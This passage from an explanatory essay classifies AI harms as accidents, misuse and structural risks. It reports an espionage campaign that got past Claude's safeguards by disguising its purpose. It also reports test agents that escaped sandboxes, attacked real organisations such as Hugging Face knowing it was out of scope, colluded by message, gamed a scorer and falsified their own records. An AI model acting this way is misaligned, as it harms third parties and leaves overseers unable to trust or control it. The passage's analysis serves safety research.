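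In the published steps of the case, no court has yet decided these questions. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, joined the Raines' suit with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned to run them. The Raines had opposed the move, which OpenAI supported. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. In the latest reported step, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers that will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

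A developer may be at fault even when a user has clearly misused its product. Hindustan Times describes a suit by the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The suit cites the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's product failed to detect the threat or was never properly designed to do so. If he planned the attack with the chatbot, he misused it by every definition in the table, but the suit's allegation concerns the company's conduct.

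### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In most of these examples, one person uses a tool that answers questions. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a case in which the tool did most of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

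People in the group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack these targets, and broke into a small number of them. They got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to go further into a network. After discovering the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

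The campaign was misuse by all three definitions, however much of the work the model did, because people chose the victims and wanted their secrets. The model's share of the work does affect how much harm a small group can do, since a group that needs people for only a tenth of the work can attack many more targets.

Outsiders have disputed three parts of Anthropic's account:

- **The model's share of the work.** The estimate comes from Anthropic's own records, and its report does not explain how it counted. A model can carry out most of the steps in an operation while people do the few that need skill. Anthropic also had to correct a statement about the speed of the attack, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.
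- **How new the attack was.** By Anthropic's own account, the group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report lacked the technical traces that other organisations would need to look for the same intruders.
- **Who was responsible.** Chinese officials rejected the accusation, and Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind its attribution.

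Anthropic could see the group's instructions to Claude, so its account of people directing the model is more reliable than the percentage it gave or its attribution. The company also had an interest in how the story looked, because the report shows that criminals and spies can exploit its product, but also that the product is powerful and that the company catches intruders.

### What limits on misuse cost legitimate users

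Anthropic could have made the campaign much harder by training Claude to refuse all work on network security. Claude would then also have refused the people who defend networks. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An ability that serves a harmful purpose usually serves legitimate ones too.
2. A developer often cannot tell from a request which purpose the user has. A criminal and a security consultant may both ask for the best ways into a particular network.
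3. A limit that stops many misusers will therefore stop some legitimate users as well.
4. Legitimate use is valuable to the user and often to others. Academics who lose access to a model, for example, can no longer examine it for faults.
5. A limit is therefore worth imposing only if the harm it prevents outweighs the value it destroys.

To compare the harm a limit prevents with the value it destroys, Anderljung and Hazell multiply a Value Ratio by a Targetedness Ratio. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how well the limit singles out misuse, and it is the product of two ratios. The first is the share of misuses the limit catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. The second is how strongly the limit affects each misuse it catches compared with each legitimate use it catches.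 (They invert the Targetedness Ratio in one sentence, but the formula and the rest of the argument require the version given here.) If the Value Ratio multiplied by the Targetedness Ratio is above 1, the limit prevents more harm than it destroys in value.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests for every 10,000 legitimate ones, and the average misuse does 50 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.5, so the model does more good than harm even without restrictions. A filter that blocks 80 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 20, so the filter is clearly worth having.

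Filters are often much less accurate. Anderljung and Hazell cite OpenAI's 2023 detector of AI-written text, which caught 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. A misuse filter with those error rates would lower the product to about 1.4. If each misuse did only 10 times as much harm as a legitimate use did good, the product would be about 0.3, and the filter would do more harm than it prevented.

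Several objections limit the argument. Some systems have hardly any legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that made fake nude images of real people, and argue that society loses nothing if a restriction makes such a system worthless. Some measures barely affect legitimate users. An invisible watermark does not stop anyone from making an AI-generated image, but it helps a social media platform label the image and may help the police trace whoever made it. Restrictions can even make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email far less useful.

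Another objection is that limits may burden honest users without stopping determined misusers. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that users could easily switch off. A fraudster turned away by one company may also go to another, so the harm a limit prevents depends on the system's uplift, meaning how much it adds to the other means available. The formula counts a blocked request as harm prevented, so it overstates the benefit of a limit whenever misusers have good alternatives. It also leaves out the cost of running the limit and any loss of privacy, though Anderljung and Hazell mention both elsewhere. They call for research to estimate the trade-off in real systems, because without such estimates the ratios only help people organise their guesses.

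Society usually deals with crime by limiting the damage and punishing offenders afterwards, when more of the facts are known. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting an AI system's abilities mainly where later measures would fail, as with chemical weapons. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could be made to propose thousands of toxic molecules, and an attack with one of them would be hard to contain. Anderljung and Hazell suggest controlled access and filters for such programs, and they think that screening orders for dangerous chemicals probably matters even more.

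They reach a different conclusion about spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personal message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. Such a message can look just like an honest business email, so a model trained never to write one would refuse much ordinary work. A filter on the recipient's side can use more information, such as whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts. Developers can still investigate customers who repeatedly produce suspicious text.

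### Whether an obedient system serves a malicious user

The trade-off between misuse and use concerns what people may do with a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a similar trade-off applies to making the system obedient at all. Their argument concerns a hypothetical AGI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work and pursues goals of its own or of its operators. This is a higher standard than Shah and colleagues set for AGI. The argument has six steps:

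1. Such an AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. An aligned AGI tries to do what its designers or users want.
3. Some of those people may want something terrible, or come to want it once they have so much power.
4. An aligned AGI would therefore allow them to bring about a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship.
5. A misaligned AGI would be of little use to a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it to follow the plan. But it might take power for itself, because power helps with almost any goal.
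6. Making an AGI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that it takes over and increases the risk that somebody misuses it.

Most objections to the takeover risk concern the claim that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power need not serve a goal better than a moderate amount, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. A system may also do better with methods suited to its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that domination would have very few drawbacks for a sufficiently superior AGI. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. "Have fun tonight" requires only limited power, but for "maximise pleasure" more power is always useful. A system can also pursue several means at once, just as people who need water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

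A further objection is that an AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently. Training might instead give it habits that different situations trigger, much as people often act without weighing their aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling an AGI would be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. Even habits could include seeking power if training had rewarded it. They acknowledge that this part of the debate is speculative and claim only that the argument for a takeover is credible, not that it is established.

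Whether alignment reduces misuse depends largely on whose wishes the AGI follows, because "designers or users" may want opposite things. A model that follows its developer's rules can refuse a malicious user, so better alignment with the developer can reduce misuse by users. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude because Claude's training had not made it obey every user. But alignment with the developer doesn't protect people from a developer who wants to dominate others, or from someone who steals the model and retrains it. Both need a system that reliably follows its controller's wishes.

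Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that each additional person with access to AGI is one more who might try to subjugate everyone else. Alternatively, several groups with their own AGIs might keep one another in check. Which view is right depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and nobody knows this because AGI does not yet exist.

It's also doubtful that a less obedient system protects people from misuse. Claude's invented findings slowed GTG-1002 down, which gives some support to the idea that an unreliable system is less useful to criminals. But these were failures of competence rather than alignment, and the group still broke into several organisations, so a system doesn't have to obey perfectly to help a criminal. Even if making systems disobedient did prevent misuse, it would deprive honest users of a dependable tool.

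Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They do not see a strict dilemma, because methods that avoid this are possible in principle. To reduce the risk, they recommend robustness, techniques for controlling AI systems whose goals may be wrong and, above all, good governance. Robustness can help a model keep refusing malicious users who try to get round its training, but only laws and institutions can restrain the people who decide what the model should refuse.

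## Other harms: structural and systemic risks

The third category covers harms that fit neither "accident" nor "misuse", so it includes at least two kinds that have little else in common.

Some of these harms come from a single system that works as designed, in a use permitted by law and by everyone involved. Suppose a bank sets its charges using a program that accurately predicts which borrowers will fall behind on their payments. The program relies partly on postcodes, so the bank charges members of a poor minority more than other customers. If nobody at the bank knew this, the higher charges would be an accident. If the bank knows and keeps the program because it is profitable, the charges are neither an accident nor misuse, because the bank has accepted them as a side effect but isn't trying to harm anyone. People can lose their privacy in a similar way. A shop may correctly predict from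 a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and, under terms she agreed to, post vouchers for baby clothes to the house she shares with her parents.

Other harms come from the combined effect of many actors. One publisher that replaces its translators with a program puts a few people out of work, but if most publishers do so, the translators may be unable to find work elsewhere. A regulator could order the bank or the shop to change its program, but an order to one publisher would barely help the translators.

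### Harm without a single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who think only about accidents and misuse will overlook harm of this kind. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

1. Analyses of accidents and misuse concentrate on the last link in a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way.
2. The remedies concentrate there too. They include ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment.
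3. Technology can also contribute much earlier in the chain, by changing what people stand to gain or lose. It can make a defensive move look like an attack, for example, or make a market look as if the winner will take everything.
4. Competent and well-meaning people may then take risks that they would otherwise avoid.
5. Changing any one person's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same, because everyone else still faces the same pressures.
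6. Some harm therefore has no single culprit, and people can reduce it only by changing the incentives, usually for many actors at once.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the European powers relied on railways to move their armies, and the timetables were so interdependent that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a vast war. The trains ran as their engineers intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as they acknowledge, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

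AI could have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, and some weapons survive because an enemy cannot find them. AI might make them easier to find by improving how states collect and process data. A government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They expect similar effects elsewhere. States will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks first if AI helps hackers more than defenders, and privacy will erode if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell.

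Existing pressures also affect how people build and use AI. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the Uber crash, and military rivalry could lead to accidents with autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was aware of that danger and thought the United States would deploy such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If officials in a rival country reason the same way, mutual suspicion could lead both sides to deploy weapons that neither trusts.

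Within one country, a legislature or a court can relieve such pressure by holding every company to the same rule. No authority can do this for states, which have to agree on rules, check compliance and punish breaches themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rivals have sometimes managed to do this, at least for a while. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is still in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

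### The single-actor test

The argument suggests that a harm is structural if no change to a single person, system or safeguard would have prevented it.

The harm from the bank's higher charges is not structural, because either a manager or an engineer could have prevented it, the manager by rejecting the program or the engineer by removing the postcodes.

If five states are racing to deploy autonomous weapons and one holds back, the other four still have each other to fear. A better safeguard on one weapon would make it less dangerous, but every government would still be under pressure to deploy its next weapon before finishing the tests. If this pressure led to an accident, the immediate cause would be a faulty weapon, but the risk of such accidents would be structural.

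Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example is less clear. Suppose only one state can track its rival's submarines. If it dismantled the tracking system, and the rival could verify this, the rival would have less reason to escalate, so one actor's decision would have reduced the danger. The example counts as structural only if one also asks whether the decision would last, because a government that still feared its rival would soon be tempted to rebuild the system. The test therefore works better for a market with many competitors than for a contest between two states.

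The single-actor test is also about prevention rather than blame. Justin, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines structural risks as risks in which harm builds up from many events, so that no one actor or action is specifically to blame. The post's example is crude oil, which has contributed to rising seas, polluted city air and aggressive oil-rich states. This definition and the single-actor test can classify the same case differently. If ten companies all skip a safety check to keep up with one another, each may deserve blame, even though one company's restraint would have changed little.

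### A perspective or a category

The main objection to making structural risk a separate category is that accidents and misuse have structural causes too. A fraudster who clones a voice to phone a pensioner could have prevented that crime by not committing it. But if he gave up fraud, others would go on phoning pensioners with tools that companies had rushed out to beat their competitors. By the single-actor test, the amount of such fraud in the country is therefore structural, even though his individual call is not.

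*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, accepts this overlap. It treats structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much people's incentives contribute to a given risk and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would. For example, the misuse of a language model to spread misinformation has a structural cause if researchers released the model because their field rewards publication.

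According to the post, it is still useful to pick out two groups of risks. In one, incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously, for instance by handing more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise compete. In the other, AI contributes to a danger that need not involve AI directly, such as nuclear war or monopoly. Both groups include cases that involve no malice or incompetence, and so are neither accidents nor misuse. The third category therefore has some members of its own, even if its boundary is vague.

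One of the post's authors later doubted the whole vocabulary, writing in reply to a comment that it mostly introduces unnecessary and confusing abstraction. The author now thought the important point was that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. One could call a harm structural when it is mostly due to incentives, but the author found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

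Another comment under the post recommends the grades of responsibility used in law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (harm the person could not have been expected to foresee). They describe the bank better than the three-part division, because the bank's higher charges are a known side effect and so count as oblique intent. But they assess one person's state of mind, so they help little with pressures that act on many people.

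Some researchers do not assign each risk to a single category. Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but say these four areas are "not a categorization". They group risks by the kind of measure that reduces them, and for a mixed case they would generally combine measures from each area. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates every risk on seven dimensions, including intent. It also warns that risks combine in practice. In its example, a race to develop AI raises international tension, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons through their software.

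The overlap between structural risks and the other categories matters little when choosing a remedy. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, requires the police to pursue the fraudster, but it also requires rules that stop companies from competing to release tools without safeguards. The structural category is less suitable for counting harms, because two careful people could sort the same cases differently.

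### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The two most prominent definitions of "systemic risk" both differ from that of structural risk, although the terms sound interchangeable. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or society, and not directly from what AI systems can do. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact. Bengio and colleagues note in their glossary that the Act's definition differs from theirs.

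Each definition can cover cases that the other excludes. If one of the most capable models could help a group make a biological weapon, the Act would class the danger as systemic, but Bengio and colleagues would list it under malicious use. If most schools adopted a simple chatbot and pupils gradually stopped learning to write, Bengio and colleagues could call that a systemic risk. It wouldn't meet the Act's definition, because the harm would come from the chatbot's wide use, not from any exceptional ability.

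A systemic risk need not be structural. In the chatbot example, if one company supplied all the schools, it could prevent the harm by changing its product, so the harm would not be structural by the single-actor test.

Other authors use both terms more loosely. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) calls the race among companies and countries to develop AI a systemic risk, because it leads them to compromise on safety and ethics. That is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) uses "structural risk" for the dangers of a dominant institution. One of its examples is surveillance where the state's priorities dominate, which leads to loss of privacy and political repression. Many of these harms would not be structural by the single-actor test, because they can have an obvious culprit, such as a government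 that orders the surveillance.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most serious harm that researchers attribute to structural causes is a permanent loss of human control over society. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through many small steps, without a sudden jump in what AI can do or the quick seizure of power by AI systems described in most accounts of an AI catastrophe.

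Their argument begins with the dependence of institutions on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have to take some account of what people want. This dependence weakens as AI systems become better than people at more and more of the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarises what Kulveit and colleagues expect to follow:

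- **The economy:** AI replaces workers, and people also lose their part in economic decisions.
- **Culture:** AI-generated material floods in and changes how culture develops, possibly by exploiting human weaknesses.
- **Politics:** AI runs an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no democratic say.

A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. People with little economic power, for instance, may find it harder to influence a government. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and by the time they have stopped, people can no longer correct them.

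This scenario is structural because each step may benefit whoever takes it. If one company keeps its human managers while its rivals switch to faster and cheaper AI, it loses business and the trend continues. Bengio and colleagues define a similar scenario in their glossary, "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI so widely that they lose control of important decisions. They discuss loss of control under malfunctions, although in the passive version every system could be working properly.

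Related work also examines how smaller problems could add up to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how AI could contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe without reaching human-level generality. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations together weaken society until it collapses.

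Critics doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, guesses that it is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might decide better and even give them more effective control over their situation. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

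In the debate that followed, critics added that people will own the AI systems and can use them to invest, give advice and produce culture. On this view, people can lose control only if the systems do not do what their owners want (misalignment) or if a few owners take power from everyone else (concentration of power). Researchers already worry about both.

Defenders of the paper reply that ownership gives people less protection than it seems. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage. If AI did all the work, she would depend entirely on property that the state had to protect. An AI system may also serve an institution without serving any person in it. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their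 history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

Neither side has data that could settle this, and the tenfold figure is a guess. They disagree largely about whether the people who formally own and command AI systems would still understand what those systems do, and whether they could overrule the systems without falling behind competitors.

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both treat technology as the force that drives society and pay too little attention to how society directs technology. Their scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and nobody puts up meaningful opposition. In reality, people act on what they expect. If a bank's customers expect it to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. The expectation of losing control to AI could similarly provoke conflict and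 new political movements long before the loss happened. Jedlička calls such a break in society, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

He says himself that his historical comparisons are mainly heuristic. They give good reason to doubt that events would run as smoothly as the scenarios suggest, but they don't show that opposition would succeed. Opponents need leverage. A strike works because the employer cannot manage without the strikers, and in the scenarios people lose that kind of power. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while companies and governments still needed people.

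*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered repeated rounds of questions. They estimated a 14 to 17 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome from competitive dynamics and from governance failures if present practice continues. They pointed to pressures from economies of scale in computing power, self-reinforcing advantages for companies with access to the best models, and links between commercial and political power. The study concludes that technical safeguards on individual models cannot remove these pressures.

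The percentages are expert opinions about competition and governance in general, not estimates for Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. The study also shows that particular people can still be responsible for a structural risk. It assigns primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, with other organisations adding further layers of defence.

### Reliance on AI and human autonomy

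Gradual disempowerment is a prediction about whole societies, but researchers can already study whether individuals who use AI lose some of their autonomy by thinking and deciding less for themselves. Bengio and colleagues review evidence on skills, judgement and emotional dependence.

One clinical study found that after clinicians had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months, their ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower than before. This is worrying for hospitals that expect staff to catch the AI's mistakes, but it is a single study of one kind of task. It does not show whether the clinicians would recover the skill with practice.

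The evidence on how AI affects people's judgement is broader. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Another study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. These effects vary in size with the task, the system's design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

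Emotional dependence is harder to assess. AI companions are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation, and some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, though some wanted companionship. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

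OpenAI's data suggest that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07 percent show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people in the first group and 490,000 in the second. These numbers show that many vulnerable people use the product, but not that it made them ill. People with existing difficulties tend to use AI more heavily, so heavy use and distress could be linked even if the chatbot had no effect. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, although some research suggests that they can amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Chatbots built for mental health care have produced small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

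Nobody has shown that these individual effects add up to a loss of autonomy across society. Some researchers fear that people with weakened decision-making skills will be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which would make institutions less accountable. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative and say methods for detecting them are lacking. Researchers also have few long-term studies, little access to developers' usage records, and no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI.

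Some precautions are possible without better evidence. Employers can run "reliance drills" to check whether their staff depend too heavily on AI, and schools can teach pupils to use it without giving up their intellectual development. But people often delegate work to AI for convenience, so they have little reason to welcome such measures. Employers may hesitate too, because a company that makes its staff practise without AI could fall behind competitors that do not.

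## Harm an AI system causes knowingly, and whether it is an accident

Accidents and misuse are both defined by what people intended, on the assumption that the AI system has no aims of its own. That assumption is harder to make about an AI agent, which can work out that an action is forbidden and take it anyway. In the summer of 2026, two developers disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests.

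### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, published that August, OpenAI explains that it was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, could attack computers, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. The prototype drove most of the attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the open internet.

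In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some of the test's 898 tasks are probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another in a software service they shared, and some agents reached the internet through it. Of the tasks the agents discussed in these messages, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

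OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could pass tasks they hadn't solved. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat.

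The agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some evidence of what they knew. In the sample that METR checked, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that the attack was part of it. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict what Fortune (2026) had reported in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger and ask for access to data. But such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to alert a person.

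The finding that agents knew the attack was out of scope comes from only 10 to 30 records. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI systems that are often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its actions. But the investigators had about 1,300 records to work from, so their account is better founded than the press reports of July.

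OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Its technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, but also misaligned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

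### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found six, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Anthropic had told them in the instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, the machines were connected to the internet. The models therefore had permission to attack only inside the simulation, but were able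 to leave it.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In all four of its runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
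- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out later that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It adds that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its environment. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, also attributes the harm to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. An AI system wrote that entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

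Anthropic's judgement fits the runs by Opus 4.7 least well. The company says that whenever a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in its detailed account, Anthropic reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

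### Why they count as accidents

The staff of both companies wanted to measure what their models could do. Unlike the victims of the espionage group GTG-1002, Hugging Face was not chosen by people. The definition of an accident refers only to what people intended, so both companies' cases are accidents, whatever the agents' own aims were. Similarly, if a guard dog gets through a broken fence and bites a postman, the bite is an accident because the owner didn't intend it, even if the dog did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also called the attack accidental in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

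Both cases also had ordinary causes of accidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that people at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again.

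OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI later found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the training runs used to make the prototype. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of badly specified goal in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot.

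Calling the break-in an accident therefore draws attention to what people could have done better. A story about an AI system that turned on its makers could instead present a careless company as the victim of its own product. But some people in the dispute over the word "accident" think that word excuses the company too.

### Why they might need a category of their own

The case for a separate category rests on which defences work, rather than on who is to blame. Suppose harm can occur only if three controls fail at once, and each control fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. A worn machine part may put the controls to the test only at intervals of years, but an agent can keep trying. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance would be higher for agents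 that learn from failed attempts and share what they find, because their later attempts would concentrate on the weakest control.

In a similar case at OpenAI, the company closed the route that agents had used in June, and other agents found a different flaw in the same service within days. This differs from an accident caused by a worn part, because agents can look for another route after engineers close one.

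Shah and colleagues use the term misalignment for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It is one of four areas that they distinguish by the main driver of risk: an adversarial user in misuse, an adversarial AI system in misalignment, the complexity of the real world in mistakes, and factors such as incentives and culture in structural risks. Because the AI system is an adversary in misalignment, addressing it requires methods from computer security as well as the standard safety engineering they recommend for mistakes.

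Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train the system to do what its developer wants. In case that fails, they recommend treating the system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may be working for someone else, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They also advise caution about using what the monitoring finds in training, because the system might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. That advice makes little sense for mistakes, since a system that doesn't know it is doing harm has no reason to hide it.

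METR found that OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained false entries. The falsifications it saw were small and aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. But the same records could mislead a company that relied on them to investigate an incident, whether the agents meant to deceive the scorer or people.

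Some evidence weighs against treating the agents as opponents. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems they could attack. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents normally have, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A clearer instruction would not stop a determined human intruder. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave 7 attackers out of 700, and a developer cannot be sure of having written the right instruction for every situation. Clearer instructions are an easy first measure, and the security measures are needed for when those instructions fail.

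### What "knowingly" means

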